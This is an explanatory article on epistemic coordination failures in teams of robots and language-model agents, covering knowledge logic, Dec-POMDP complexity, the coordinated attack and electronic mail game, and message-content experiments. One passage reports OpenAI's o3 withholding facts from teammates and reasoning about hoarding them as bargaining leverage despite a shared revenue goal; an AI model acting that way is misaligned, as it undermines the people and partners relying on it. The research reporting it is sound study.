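# Epistemic coordination failures in cooperative tasks: withheld information, ignored partner constraints and misrouted messages

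## Shared goals, private information and limited messages

An epistemic coordination failure occurs when a team with a shared goal fails because of how knowledge is distributed among its members, even though together they had the information and ability to succeed. The members can be people, robots or programs. Psychologists have studied such failures in human groups since the 1980s, and computer scientists began studying a similar problem in networks of machines in the same decade. Developers now also build teams of language-model agents, which are large language models that observe, send messages and act in a loop.

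An invented case illustrates three forms of this failure. Two warehouse robots, A and B, share one score and have ten minutes to move a crate from the cold room to the right shelf. A has the order sheet, so it knows the crate belongs on shelf 7, but it has no lift. B has a lift and can reach all twelve shelves, but it cannot enter the cold room because its battery fails there. Both robots have an access list that records this restriction. Each may send one message. They can succeed if A brings the crate to the cold-room door and sends B the message "shelf 7", and B then lifts the crate into place.

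Suppose that A brings out the crate and then drives off to other jobs without telling B the shelf number. B finds the crate and puts it on shelf 4, guessing that it belongs there because crates of that size usually do. A's message arrives in the last minute, too late for B to move the crate. This is withheld information, meaning that one agent has a fact another needs but never sends it or sends it too late. The term does not imply intent. In this case, A failed to work out that B was about to guess.

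Run the task again, and this time A sends its message at once: fetch the crate from the cold room and put it on shelf 7. A then leaves for the far end of the building. B cannot obey, spends its own message on saying so, and the ten minutes run out while A is driving back. A has ignored a partner constraint, because its request relied on B doing what B cannot do. The term also covers plans that rely on a partner acting on something it does not know. (By that wider test the first run contains an ignored constraint too. The categories overlap.)

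In a third run, A promptly sends "shelf 7", but to the loading-dock terminal, which B never reads. This is a misrouted message, meaning one that goes to an unreachable or wrong recipient, or whose content is less useful than what the recipient needed. A message that reached B but reported only that the cold-room door was shut again would also count. The three names are adapted, with small changes, from the failure patterns that *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies in a benchmark of household tasks for language-model agents.

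### Who knows what

Each robot sees only part of the state of the world, a condition called partial observability. The shelf number is A's private information, something one agent knows and at least one partner does not. Mathematicians usually model such a team as a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), in which the agents share one reward and each has its own observations.

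Most of the trouble arises because A cannot send B everything it has seen. Real teams have a message budget, a limit on how many messages or how much text an agent may send. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) lists the usual causes: bandwidth, memory, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and observations in a form the partner cannot read. Even a complete transmission may not help if the receiver cannot turn it into a correct answer. Experimenters set the budget in different units. Juneja and colleagues cap the number of messages. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) cap the text at 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens (word fragments) in their main experiments. In *HiComm*, Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026) train agents by trial and error and fix the length of the list of numbers that one agent can pass to another at each step.

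Logicians write K_i(φ) for "agent i knows φ", where φ is any statement. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) require that an agent know only what is true and that its knowledge depend only on its own history, meaning what it started with and what it has observed since. Formally, agent i knows φ if φ holds in every situation that i cannot tell apart from the actual one. Before any message arrives, B cannot tell apart twelve situations, one for each shelf, so it does not know that the crate belongs on shelf 7, even if it guesses 7.

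The operator K can be nested, and the number of nested K's is the nesting depth. Suppose φ is "the crate belongs on shelf 7" and messages sometimes go missing.

- **Depth 1**, K_B(φ): B knows the shelf. B needs this to put the crate in the right place, and A's message supplies it.
- **Depth 2**, K_A(K_B(φ)): A knows that B knows the shelf. A needs this before it can safely drive off, and a reply from B supplies it.
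- **Depth 3**, K_B(K_A(K_B(φ))): B knows that A knows that B knows. B needs this if it is to stop waiting at the door in case A repeats the instruction. Only a second message from A could supply it, and A has none left.

Halpern and Moses point out that when delivery is uncertain, each message that arrives adds at most one level of nested knowledge. Counting the K's is safer than using the terms "first-order" or "second-order" reasoning, because writers start the count in different places. Juneja and colleagues equate a single K with zeroth-order reasoning in one passage and with order 1 in a table. They also use a looser test of knowledge, under which an agent knows a fact once it has observed it or received it in a message.

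Distributed knowledge is what a team would know if its members pooled everything they know. In a simple example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. Neither alone can tell whether the right connector arrived, but the pair has distributed knowledge of the answer. In an epistemic coordination failure, the team's distributed knowledge is enough for the task, but the agent who has to act lacks the part it needs.

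At the other extreme is common knowledge: everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that these extra levels change what people can do. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other's forehead but not their own, so each knows that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice does not know that Bob knows this, because if her own forehead were clean, he would see no mud. Their father now tells them both together that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is. Both say no. He asks again and both say yes, because each has reasoned that the other would have said yes the first time on seeing a clean forehead. Both children already knew what their father announced, but if he had told each of them privately, it would not have helped them work out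 the answer.

### Reporting a belief and using it

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others know, believe and intend. In the second warehouse run, A might well have answered correctly if an engineer had asked whether B could enter the cold room, since the answer is on the access list, but A sent the request anyway. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to report or predict a partner's state of mind or behaviour on request, which they measure by the error in an agent's predictions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to use that understanding when choosing one's own actions. They measure it by regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than it would from the best possible response to its partner.

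The first experiment was 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always repeats one move. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so against constant Rock, random play averages 0 points a round and constant Paper earns 1. The language model LLaMA-2 70B predicted its opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret (how far it scored below the best move) was 0.97 points a round, about as bad as random play. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

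The split also occurs in reverse. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained to reason step by step, cut its regret to 0.07 while predicting only 64% of the moves. These models are long out of date, and Rock, Paper, Scissors is a contest rather than a team task, though a similar gap appeared in a repeated game that rewards players for coordinating. The results still show that a model can be good at predicting moves or at choosing its own without being good at both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the split as a case of a wider "knowing-doing gap".

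Not every breakdown in a team of agents is due to poor theory of mind. *ToMAS* (2026) hypothesizes that weak functional reasoning about partners explains only some failures, and allows that others come from a bad protocol or a misused tool and don't involve beliefs about a partner.

### Conflicts of interest and lack of skill

A team can also fail because its members want different things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call failure among agents with the same goal miscoordination and failure among agents with different goals conflict. Agents have the same goal in this sense only if their preferences are identical, as when teammates win a prize together or not at all. Symmetric preferences, as when two agents each want a prize that only one can win, are not enough. The two robots meet this standard because they earn a single score. Few human teams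 meet it completely, because a player who wants the team to win may also want to score the winning point.

Private information can produce either kind of failure, so finding that someone withheld a fact does not settle which kind occurred. Miscoordination can also happen when nobody lacks facts about the task. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which send drivers to the right, and another on Indian rules, which send them to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both drivers saw the same scene description, but they had learned different conventions.

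Agents that are told they share a goal do not necessarily act on it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model a task in which each needed facts that others held, and a public directory listed who held what. The instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. A sender lost nothing by sharing a fact but also earned nothing extra. The experimenters then had ordinary code handle one side of the exchange. When the code answered every request, OpenAI's o3 (a model from 2025) achieved 95% of what perfect play would yield. When the code made the requests and o3 had to answer them, the figure fell to 15%. The model could evidently request facts and submit work, but it did not send facts, or did not send them in time. Its written reasoning included plans to hold back facts to bargain with. Information counts as withheld whatever the motive,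 or without one, but missing knowledge about partners does not explain this case well. *ToMAS* likewise classes poor coordination where agents lose nothing by helping as a cooperation deficit, distinct from failures that arise because knowledge is scattered.

### Three reference scores

Lack of skill is the other rival explanation, and a comparison of three scores can test for it. The same agents attempt the same tasks under three conditions:

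- **Full information:** every agent receives all the facts at the start.
- **No communication:** the agents keep their private information and may send nothing.
- **Actual performance:** the agents keep their private information and may send the messages that the task allows.

Better messages cannot help robots complete a task that they fail even with full information. Juneja and colleagues therefore filter their tasks by giving every robot all the private information and discarding any task the robots still fail. Without this filter, 51% of their automatically generated tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information, and failures on those tasks would have looked like coordination failures.

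The three scores combine into the share of the gap that communication closes:

share of gap closed = (actual − no talk) / (full information − no talk)

Suppose that a pair of robots completes 10 of 100 tasks without talking, 40 with messages and 80 with full information. Messages then provide (40 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 30/70, or 43%, of the improvement that full information would bring. The pair still completes 40 fewer tasks than it would with full information because the information is scattered between the robots. They probably fail the other 20 tasks for lack of skill, since they fail them even with full information.

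Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, apply the same calculation to hidden profiles, group decisions in which the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option. Their floor is the average accuracy of individual members before discussion. On three such tasks, the accuracy of human groups rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it. People with full information scored 60.4%, so the groups closed 54% of the gap. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% under full information, and closed 31% of the gap. To identify models that reason well as a group, Li and colleagues require a full-information score above 80% and closure of more than 40% of the gap.

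They are right to ask for both, because the share can mislead on its own. A team that scores 10, 12 and 15 has closed 40% of its gap, nearly as much as the robots above, but its main problem is that it can hardly do the task. The full-information score may also be unreachable. With a budget of one message, even a perfect team might not reach 80. Juneja and colleagues address this by using an automatic planner to check that a solution exists within the message budget. The share also doesn't show whether a sender left out the decisive fact or a receiver misused it, so Chu and Shen also record which facts reached the agent that makes the final decision.

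A conflict of interest could produce the same three scores of 10, 40 and 80, because a robot that earned a bonus for its own deliveries could withhold the shelf number on purpose. Experimenters have to rule this out by giving the team a single joint reward, or test for it separately, as Yadav and colleagues did.

Evidence about these failures comes from four kinds of source. Mathematical proofs show what no team can do under given limits. Controlled comparisons in artificial settings come from laboratory tasks for people and language models, and from Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand except their own. Records of software projects and accidents describe real work, but nobody can rerun the events with full information. Trials of remedies show whether changing what agents send, or how they send it, changes the result.

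## Mathematical limits on teams that cannot see the same things

Before anyone can prove that no team could do better, they have to fix what each member sees, what it can do and what counts as success. The Dec-POMDP fixes all three. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for two agents with these elements:

- S, a finite set of states, including a starting state. In the warehouse, a state records where the crate and both robots are and which shelf the order sheet names.
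- A₁ and A₂, the actions open to each agent, such as driving, lifting or waiting.
- P, a table of probabilities for how the world changes. It gives the chance of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂.
- R, the reward for each such step. The team gets one number, not one per agent.
- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the observations that each agent can receive.
- O, a table with the chance that agent 1 observes o₁ while agent 2 observes o₂ after a given step.
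- T, the horizon, which is the number of steps before the task ends.

Messages need no element of their own, because sending one can count as an action and receiving one as an observation.

A plan for the team is a pair of policies, one per agent. Each policy maps the agent's own history of observations to its next action. A's policy can't contain the rule "wait if B has seen an empty shelf", because A has no access to what B has seen. This separation begins only when the robots start to move, so one designer who knows every table may still write both policies together in advance.

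An agent working alone can compress its history into a probability for each state of the world without losing anything it needs. A team member generally can't, because its best move also depends on what its partner will do, which depends on what the partner has observed. For example, two histories might leave agent A equally sure that a crate belongs on shelf 7 but differ in whether partner B's reply has arrived.

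The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the length of a task when each agent's actions can depend on its whole history of observations. Suppose two agents each have only two actions and two possible observations, and the task has five steps. Each agent can have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different histories when it chooses an action, so it has 2³¹ policies, or about 2 billion. The pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint plans. With ten steps, the number of policies for a single agent has 308 digits.

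### Why two agents are harder to plan for than one

A problem with many possible plans can still be easy if some method can skip most of them. Bernstein and colleagues therefore studied the yes-or-no question of whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward. They proved that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can write down and check a guessed solution in exponential time, which grows like 2 raised to a power of the problem's size. A problem is NEXP-complete if it is in NEXP and every other problem in NEXP can be translated into it.

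No algorithm can therefore answer the question for every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. If NEXP is larger than the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in exponential time, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. For one agent with a partial view, the same question is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough to answer it. For one agent that sees everything, it is P-complete, so a computer can answer it in polynomial time.

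The proof turns a floor-tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. It is easiest to follow in an earlier conference paper of the same title by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000). The puzzle is to decide whether a huge square floor can be tiled using a given set of tile types and rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the two-agent task, two positions on the floor are chosen at random and each agent is shown one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its position. The team scores −1 if the answers break a rule (for example, different tiles for the same position or a forbidden pair of neighbours) and 0 otherwise.

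If each agent could see both positions, the two could agree on a compatible pair of tiles. Since neither knows what the other has seen, they can be sure of compatible answers only if they have agreed beforehand on a tile for every position. An expected score of 0 is therefore possible exactly when a valid tiling of the whole floor exists, so finding the best plan for the agents is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

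Ignorance about the world is not the main source of the difficulty. The 2002 paper proves the same hardness for two agents whose observations would together always reveal the exact state, so that the team has distributed knowledge of the state. The conference paper makes the point for three agents by adding a third that sees the entire state but can neither act nor communicate, which leaves the problem exactly as hard as before.

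These worst-case results rule out a fast method that finds the best plan for every possible task, and guaranteeing a plan close to the best can be just as hard. But many particular tasks are easy, including the warehouse task, for which anyone can write a perfect plan in a minute. Some of the difficulty also isn't specific to teams. When tasks have no time limit, no algorithm can answer the question for every Dec-POMDP, but this is already true for one agent with a partial view.

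### What free communication changes

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add messages to the model as a separate kind of action with its own penalty. They assume that messages arrive instantly and correctly and that everyone knows this. If messages also carry no penalty and can include everything an agent observes, then sharing every observation is at least as good as any other way of communicating, because agents who hear everything can work out what they would have done if less had been shared, and do that if it is better. The team then acts like a single agent that has everyone's observations and controls everyone's actions, and planning for it is no harder than planning for one agent.

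Their results for different kinds of team are:

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages that may cost something | Free, instant and complete messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Pooled observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Pooled observations leave some doubt | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

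NP, the class in the bottom row, contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. The table does not measure performance. Switching off every sensor, as in the bottom row, makes the best plan easier to find, but that plan will usually perform worse, as Pynadath and Tambe point out.

Free and complete messages are rare in practice, and a message budget rules them out by definition. Designers therefore often fall back on rules of thumb for when to send something. STEAM, a system that Tambe built to coordinate software agents, announces that the team has reached its goal only if

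τ × C_m > C_c

where τ is the probability that some teammates have not noticed, C_m is the cost of their carrying on regardless, and C_c is the cost of the message. With a 20% chance of a loss of 50, for example, an announcement is worth sending if it costs less than 10. The rule looks sensible, but Pynadath and Tambe found that it tends to produce unnecessary messages in a wide range of tasks. Earlier work had treated one such case as an anomaly.

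### Plans that nobody can improve alone

Economists studied teams of this kind before computer scientists did. In the team theory that Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s onwards, each member receives some information and uses a rule to choose an action based on it, and all members share one payoff. A set of rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only their own rule. The best set of rules always meets this condition, but a poor set can meet it too.

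Suppose that a crate belongs on shelf 1 or shelf 2 with equal probability, and the team earns 1 point for placing it on the right shelf. A knows the right shelf and controls a lamp. B can see the lamp and has to place the crate. Under the current rules, A never switches the lamp on and B always chooses shelf 1, so the expected payoff is 0.5. The payoff stays at 0.5 if only one of them changes, because B ignores the lamp if only A starts to signal, and the lamp never comes on if only B starts to watch it. If both change, so that a lit lamp means shelf 2, they earn 1 point every time.

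Any method that improves one agent at a time can get stuck at 0.5. Bernstein and colleagues note that the approximate planning algorithms of their day could guarantee at best a plan that small changes would not improve. Radner proved in 1962 that getting stuck in this way is impossible if, roughly, the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the actions (a single hill) and nobody's action affects what anyone else observes. The lamp example violates the second condition because A's action determines what B sees.

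### Actions that double as signals

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed how much trouble unshared information can cause, even when the payoff has a simple form. In his counterexample, controller 1 sees a number x exactly and may shift it, which adds a penalty. Controller 2 sees the shifted number blurred by noise and subtracts its best estimate of that number from it. The square of whatever remains is added to the pair's penalty. In a common benchmark version, x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty for a shift is 0.04 times its square.

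If controller 1 leaves x alone, controller 2's errors give an average cost of 0.96. If controller 1 cancels x completely, controller 2 has nothing left to do, but the shifts give a cost of 1.00. In problems of this type, an optimal rule for a single controller with perfect memory is to respond in proportion to its estimate of the state, so proportional rules are a natural choice here. The best pair of proportional rules also has a cost of about 0.96. This pair is also person-by-person optimal, because the best reply to a proportional rule is another proportional rule.

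If controller 1 shifts every positive x to +5 and every negative x to −5, the shifts cost 0.40 on average. Controller 2 can nearly always tell +5 from −5 through the noise, so it subtracts the right number and leaves almost nothing. This cuts the pair's cost by more than half because controller 1 uses the shift as a message as well as a correction. Computer searches later found rules with more steps that cost only about 0.17.

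Limiting the number of messages therefore doesn't necessarily limit communication. Pynadath and Tambe similarly note that in their no-messages case, an ordinary action may still convey information to a teammate. Hanabi players rely on this when they read meaning into the card a partner plays. The no-communication score from the previous section can also reflect information that agents convey through their actions.

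### The coordinated attack

So far, we have assumed that messages always arrive. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour and may get lost or be captured. They start with no plan to attack, and neither will attack without being certain that the other will too. Halpern and Moses show that the generals will never attack, even if every messenger happens to get through that night.

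The proof removes messages one at a time. Suppose some procedure guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries, and take the smallest number that works. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the recipient must also attack if the last message does not arrive. That message was therefore unnecessary, so a smaller number would have worked, which contradicts the choice of the smallest. The only remaining possibility is an attack with no deliveries, in which case the second general has never heard of the plan.

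Halpern and Moses trace the result to common knowledge. Any procedure that guarantees a joint attack would make the attack common knowledge at the moment it happens. But when messages can always go missing, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Two people with a shared clock, for example, can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock without exchanging messages. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, report that philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists have all found common knowledge to be necessary for perfect coordination.

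Reliable delivery isn't always enough for common knowledge. If every message arrives but may take any length of time, the same proof applies. If a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so common knowledge is never reached. A shared clock solves this last problem, because a message that states when A sent it becomes common knowledge one second after that time.

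By this standard, people don't gain common knowledge from a spoken announcement either, because listeners take it in at slightly different moments. Yet people and computers coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses explain that only perfectly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and most tasks require less. Often everyone just needs to act within a short interval, or the second party just needs to follow with high probability. They note that it is easy to construct a procedure that meets the second condition when messages have a known chance of arriving.

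### Acting on messages that may not arrive

The following example puts numbers on this. Two agents share a payoff, and only one of them, the sender, can see whether there is a hazard. If there is one, acting together earns 10, acting alone costs 20 and doing nothing earns 0. Each message has a 10% chance of going missing, independently of the others, and costs nothing. Without a hazard nobody sends anything and nobody acts. With a hazard, four rules give these results:

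| Rule | Both act | One acts alone | Nobody acts | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Sender acts, receiver acts on one message | 90% | 10% | 0% | 7 |
| Receiver acts on one message, sender waits for an acknowledgement | 81% | 9% | 10% | 6.3 |
| Sender acts and sends the message twice, receiver acts on either copy | 99% | 1% | 0% | 9.7 |

For the rule with one message, the payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting for an acknowledgement lowers the payoff because it only moves the risk of acting alone from the sender to the receiver, which can't tell whether its acknowledgement arrived. Each further confirmation the agents require multiplies the payoff by 0.9.

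An acknowledgement does help if its absence prompts the sender to try again. A sender that always acts, and repeats the message once if it hears nothing back, also earns 9.7 and sends the second copy only 19% of the time. The 9.7 assumes that the two copies are lost independently. If a jammed radio blocks both copies whenever it blocks one, the second adds nothing and the payoff falls back to 7.

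No payoff in the table reaches 10, and no number of copies would raise it that far. With three copies the payoff is 9.97. The remaining doubt matters more when the penalty for acting alone is larger. A rule with one message beats doing nothing as long as that penalty is below 90, and a rule with two copies does so as long as it is below 990. The generals, who refuse any risk, behave as if the penalty were infinite.

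### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that players can still fail to coordinate when they don't require certainty and care only about their expected payoffs. One of two players learns whether they are in an ordinary situation or a less likely one in which both would gain by acting. In the less likely situation, that player's computer automatically sends a message, the other computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

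Suppose the first player's computer has sent its message and received no reply. With the numbers from the hazard example, either the message went missing (10%) or it arrived and the reply went missing (0.9 × 10% = 9%). The chance that the other player never received the message is therefore 10/19, or 53%, and a player who has received nothing does not act. In Rubinstein's game, a player who acts alone bears the loss and the other player gets 0. Acting now has an expected payoff of (9 × 10 − 10 × 20)/19 = −5.8, so the first player does not act.

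The second player, after receiving one message and no further confirmation, faces the same calculation and also does nothing. The argument repeats at every step, so if the players do nothing in the ordinary situation, they also do nothing in the other one, even after a thousand confirmations. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing of messages and for larger groups that meet publicly but never all at once.

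In Rubinstein's game, the player who acts alone bears the whole loss, so it is not quite a team task. If the players shared the loss, acting after receiving no reply would still have an expected payoff of −5.8, but not acting would have an expected payoff of −9.5, because the other player may have received the message and be about to act alone. The first player would do better to act, and so would have no reason to abandon the rule that earns 7. "Never act" would also still be person-by-person optimal, since acting while the other player does nothing loses 20. A true team could therefore get stuck on the worse rule, as with the unlit lamp, but it can avoid this by agreeing on the better rule in advance.

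### Common p-belief

Players with separate payoffs can often coordinate too if their beliefs are strong enough. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with belief of at least some probability p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it at least probability p, everyone gives at least probability p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. An equivalent definition avoids this endless list. An event is p-evident if everyone gives it at least probability p whenever it happens. A fact is common p-belief exactly when a p-evident event has happened that leads everyone to give the fact at least probability p.

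In the hazard example with one message and no replies, when there is a hazard and the message arrives, the receiver is certain of both facts and the sender assigns them a probability of 90%, so the hazard is common 0.9-belief. Sending two copies makes it common 0.99-belief. A player who would bear the loss alone should act if the other player's probability of acting is at least two thirds, the point at which the expected gain (2/3 × 10) equals the expected loss (1/3 × 20). Both 0.9 and 0.99 exceed this threshold. But with Rubinstein's automatic replies, a sender who hears nothing back assigns a probability of only 9/19, or 47%, to the message having arrived, which is well below two thirds.

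The extra confirmations have weakened the shared belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows more generally that giving people more information can reduce common p-belief. It also shows that each player can believe the fact with high probability, believe that the other believes it, believe that the other believes that they believe it, and so on through the endless list, without the fact being common p-belief. This list of separate beliefs can hold almost all the time while the fact is never common p-belief for any p above one half, because a player can find each of two statements likely without finding it likely that both are true.

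### From theorems to particular teams

These theorems concern ideal reasoners, who draw every conclusion their information allows and make no arithmetic mistakes, so the limits also apply to real teams under the same assumptions. But we usually can't infer from a real team's failure that it reached one of these limits. In the first warehouse run, one timely message would have been enough, and the mathematics of lost messages and exponential search does not explain why A failed to send it. To attribute a failure to a mathematical limit, an investigator would have to show that no plan could have succeeded within the message budget. The planner that Juneja and colleagues use is designed to check whether such a plan exists.

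In practice, letting agents communicate can make a team perform worse. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) starts from the theorem that good communication can make planning for a team as easy as planning for one agent. It then tests pairs of simulated household robots that exchange messages, with language models from 2024 as planners. Dialogue cut the rate at which both robots chose the same action on the same object by 41 to 93 percentage points, but the pairs completed fewer tasks than silent pairs did. Ideal agents could have avoided that loss by sending no messages and ignoring any they received.

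## What a message must contain

An agent whose budget is too small to send everything it has observed has to leave something out, and the team can then fail even if every message arrives. Chu and Shen divide the problem into three requirements. Sufficiency requires the message format to preserve whatever the joint decision depends on. Selection requires the sender to pick out the relevant evidence and transmit it. Utilisation requires the receiver to draw the right conclusion from what arrives. In the warehouse, "shelf 7" is a sufficient message. Selection fails if A never sends it, and utilisation fails if B reads it but still drives to shelf 4.

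Chu and Shen test each requirement on artificial tasks for which they can calculate the right answer exactly. Most of their results come from two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B.

### Honest probabilities that lose the evidence

One way to save space is to send a conclusion instead of the evidence for it. An agent with a page of sensor readings might report only that a machine is 70% likely to be faulty. To measure what this loses, let Y be a yes-or-no outcome, S the information that everyone shares, and U the private evidence of all the agents together. P* is the list of probabilities that the agents would report if each reasoned perfectly from S and its own evidence. The reporting loss is

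Δ = I(Y; U | S, P*)

where I stands for mutual information. In words, Δ is how much someone who already knows the shared information and every agent's honest probability could still learn about the outcome from the private evidence. The unit comes from a scoring rule called log loss, which charges a forecaster minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A 50% forecast costs log 2, or 0.693 nats, and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. Δ is the lowest expected loss achievable from the reports minus the lowest achievable from the evidence itself. Better arithmetic by the agents cannot reduce it, because the definition already assumes perfect reports.

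In the connector example from the first section, one agent knows the order and the other knows the delivery. Suppose that connectors are round or square with equal probability, and that the order and the delivery are independent. The first agent sees that the customer ordered a round connector, but this doesn't help it predict the delivery, so its honest probability of a match is 50%. It would also be 50% if the customer had ordered a square one, and the second agent is in the same position. Someone who receives only these two probabilities still has to say 50%, which gives a log loss of 0.693 nats, but would know that the connectors don't match if the agents had reported "round" and "square" instead. Δ is therefore 0.693 nats, which is all the initial uncertainty, although both agents were honest and reasoned correctly.

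The same format loses nothing in a monitoring task. Three agents each have a private reading from a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three know the result of a shared inspection. The sensors' errors are independent of one another. Suppose that a fault has a prior probability of 50%, the inspection is right 75% of the time, and all the readings point to a fault. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1. One sensor reading multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each agent reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. The correct rule divides out the extra counts:

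joint odds = (product of the n reported odds) / (odds from shared information)ⁿ⁻¹

Here that is 343/9, or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of 97.4%. Someone with all the raw readings would get the same answer, while averaging the three reports would give only 87.5%. Over all 32 patterns of readings in the experiment, the corrected rule had an expected loss of 0.440 nats, the same as using the raw readings. The loss was 0.514 for averaging and 0.560 for multiplying without the correction.

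A more detailed connector task adds capacity and temperature limits to the order. With the corrected rule, probability reports led to the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications led to it in all 60. Always answering "no" would do about as well as the probability reports, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible.

Chu and Shen then varied Δ across nine versions of another task, in which each agent holds half of a clue that is useless without the other half. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty for sending probabilities instead of facts was within 0.020 nats of Δ in all nine versions. The smaller model's penalty matched Δ less closely because the model made errors in stating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

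### Asking before answering

A sender may have a good message format and still not know which fact its partner needs. Computer scientists call the simplest version the INDEX problem. One agent holds a table of K entries, each 0 or 1, and the other knows which entry the team needs. If only the table holder can send messages, it must send K bits to guarantee success. There are 2^K possible tables, but a message of K − 1 bits can take only half as many values, so at least two different tables must produce the same message. Those tables differ in some entry, and a partner who needs that entry will get it wrong for one of the two tables.

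The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) prove that the required message length still grows in proportion to K even if a few errors are allowed. For instance, if a table has at least 300 entries and the message has a tenth as many bits, the answer to a random question about a random table is wrong at least one time in eight. If the partner may speak first, it can name the entry in about log₂ K bits and receive the answer in one more, so a table of 1,024 entries needs 11 bits instead of 1,024.

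In Chu and Shen's version, the table is a repair manual that lists whether each error code requires service. They used 50 manuals with 16 entries and 50 with 64, and a budget of 64 tokens. When the agent with the error code spoke first, both Qwen models got all 100 answers right. In the one-shot version, ordinary code sent as many rows of the manual as would fit. These included the needed row in 29 cases, and the model that read the message answered 74 correctly. It had to guess in the other 71 cases, with some help from knowing that exactly half of the entries in each manual require service. When the table holder knew the error code from the start, both methods scored 100, so asking helped because the sender otherwise didn't know which row was needed.

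The advantage also depends on how the sender writes the table. The messages above had entries such as "E017=1", which use about seven tokens to convey one bit. Hexadecimal notation packs four entries into one character. A complete manual of 64 entries, together with the error code, then takes at most 33 tokens. In this notation, one-shot messages led to the right answer in all 50 cases tested, as asking first did. The theorem still holds, but it describes how the cost grows, and 64 bits are few enough to send outright. With 1,024 entries, the complete message takes 233 to 251 tokens, compared with 28 for a question and its answer. (Asking is expensive in another way, because it takes three calls to the model instead of one. At this size the models generated and read about 42,600 tokens per question, against 5,100 for the one-shot message.)

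Selection can also fail because a model sends less than it could. In one test, the Qwen models chose which rows to send without knowing the question. Seven rows would fit, but the experimenters had advised sending at most five. The smaller model sent 2.8 on average and the larger one 4.9, and the needed row arrived in only 10 and 19 of the 100 cases, respectively. Similar advice did more damage in the detailed connector task when the agents took turns. The first speaker had room for its three relevant facts, but its instructions suggested sending at most two, which caused the agents to withhold information. The temperature requirement was missing from 46 of 60 conversations for the smaller model and 40 for the larger. Every wrong answer in these conversations followed a missing fact, and the same models answered correctly when they had all the facts.

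Asking first also doesn't help if the agent with the question doesn't ask it. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model from another family, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, nearly always by sending an empty message. It answered 35 questions correctly, compared with 37 when it used one-shot messages. It was correct in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the right row arrived. Qwen 9B omitted the question only occasionally, but when it did, the reader usually gave a wrong answer with complete certainty, where it should have answered 50%.

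### Using what arrives

To isolate utilisation, Chu and Shen gave Qwen 27B the complete table of 1,024 entries in hexadecimal, along with the error code. The model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and all 25 when they raised the limit to 32,768 and left the prompts unchanged. Three errors are a small sample, but the rerun shows that the message contained enough information to answer every question.

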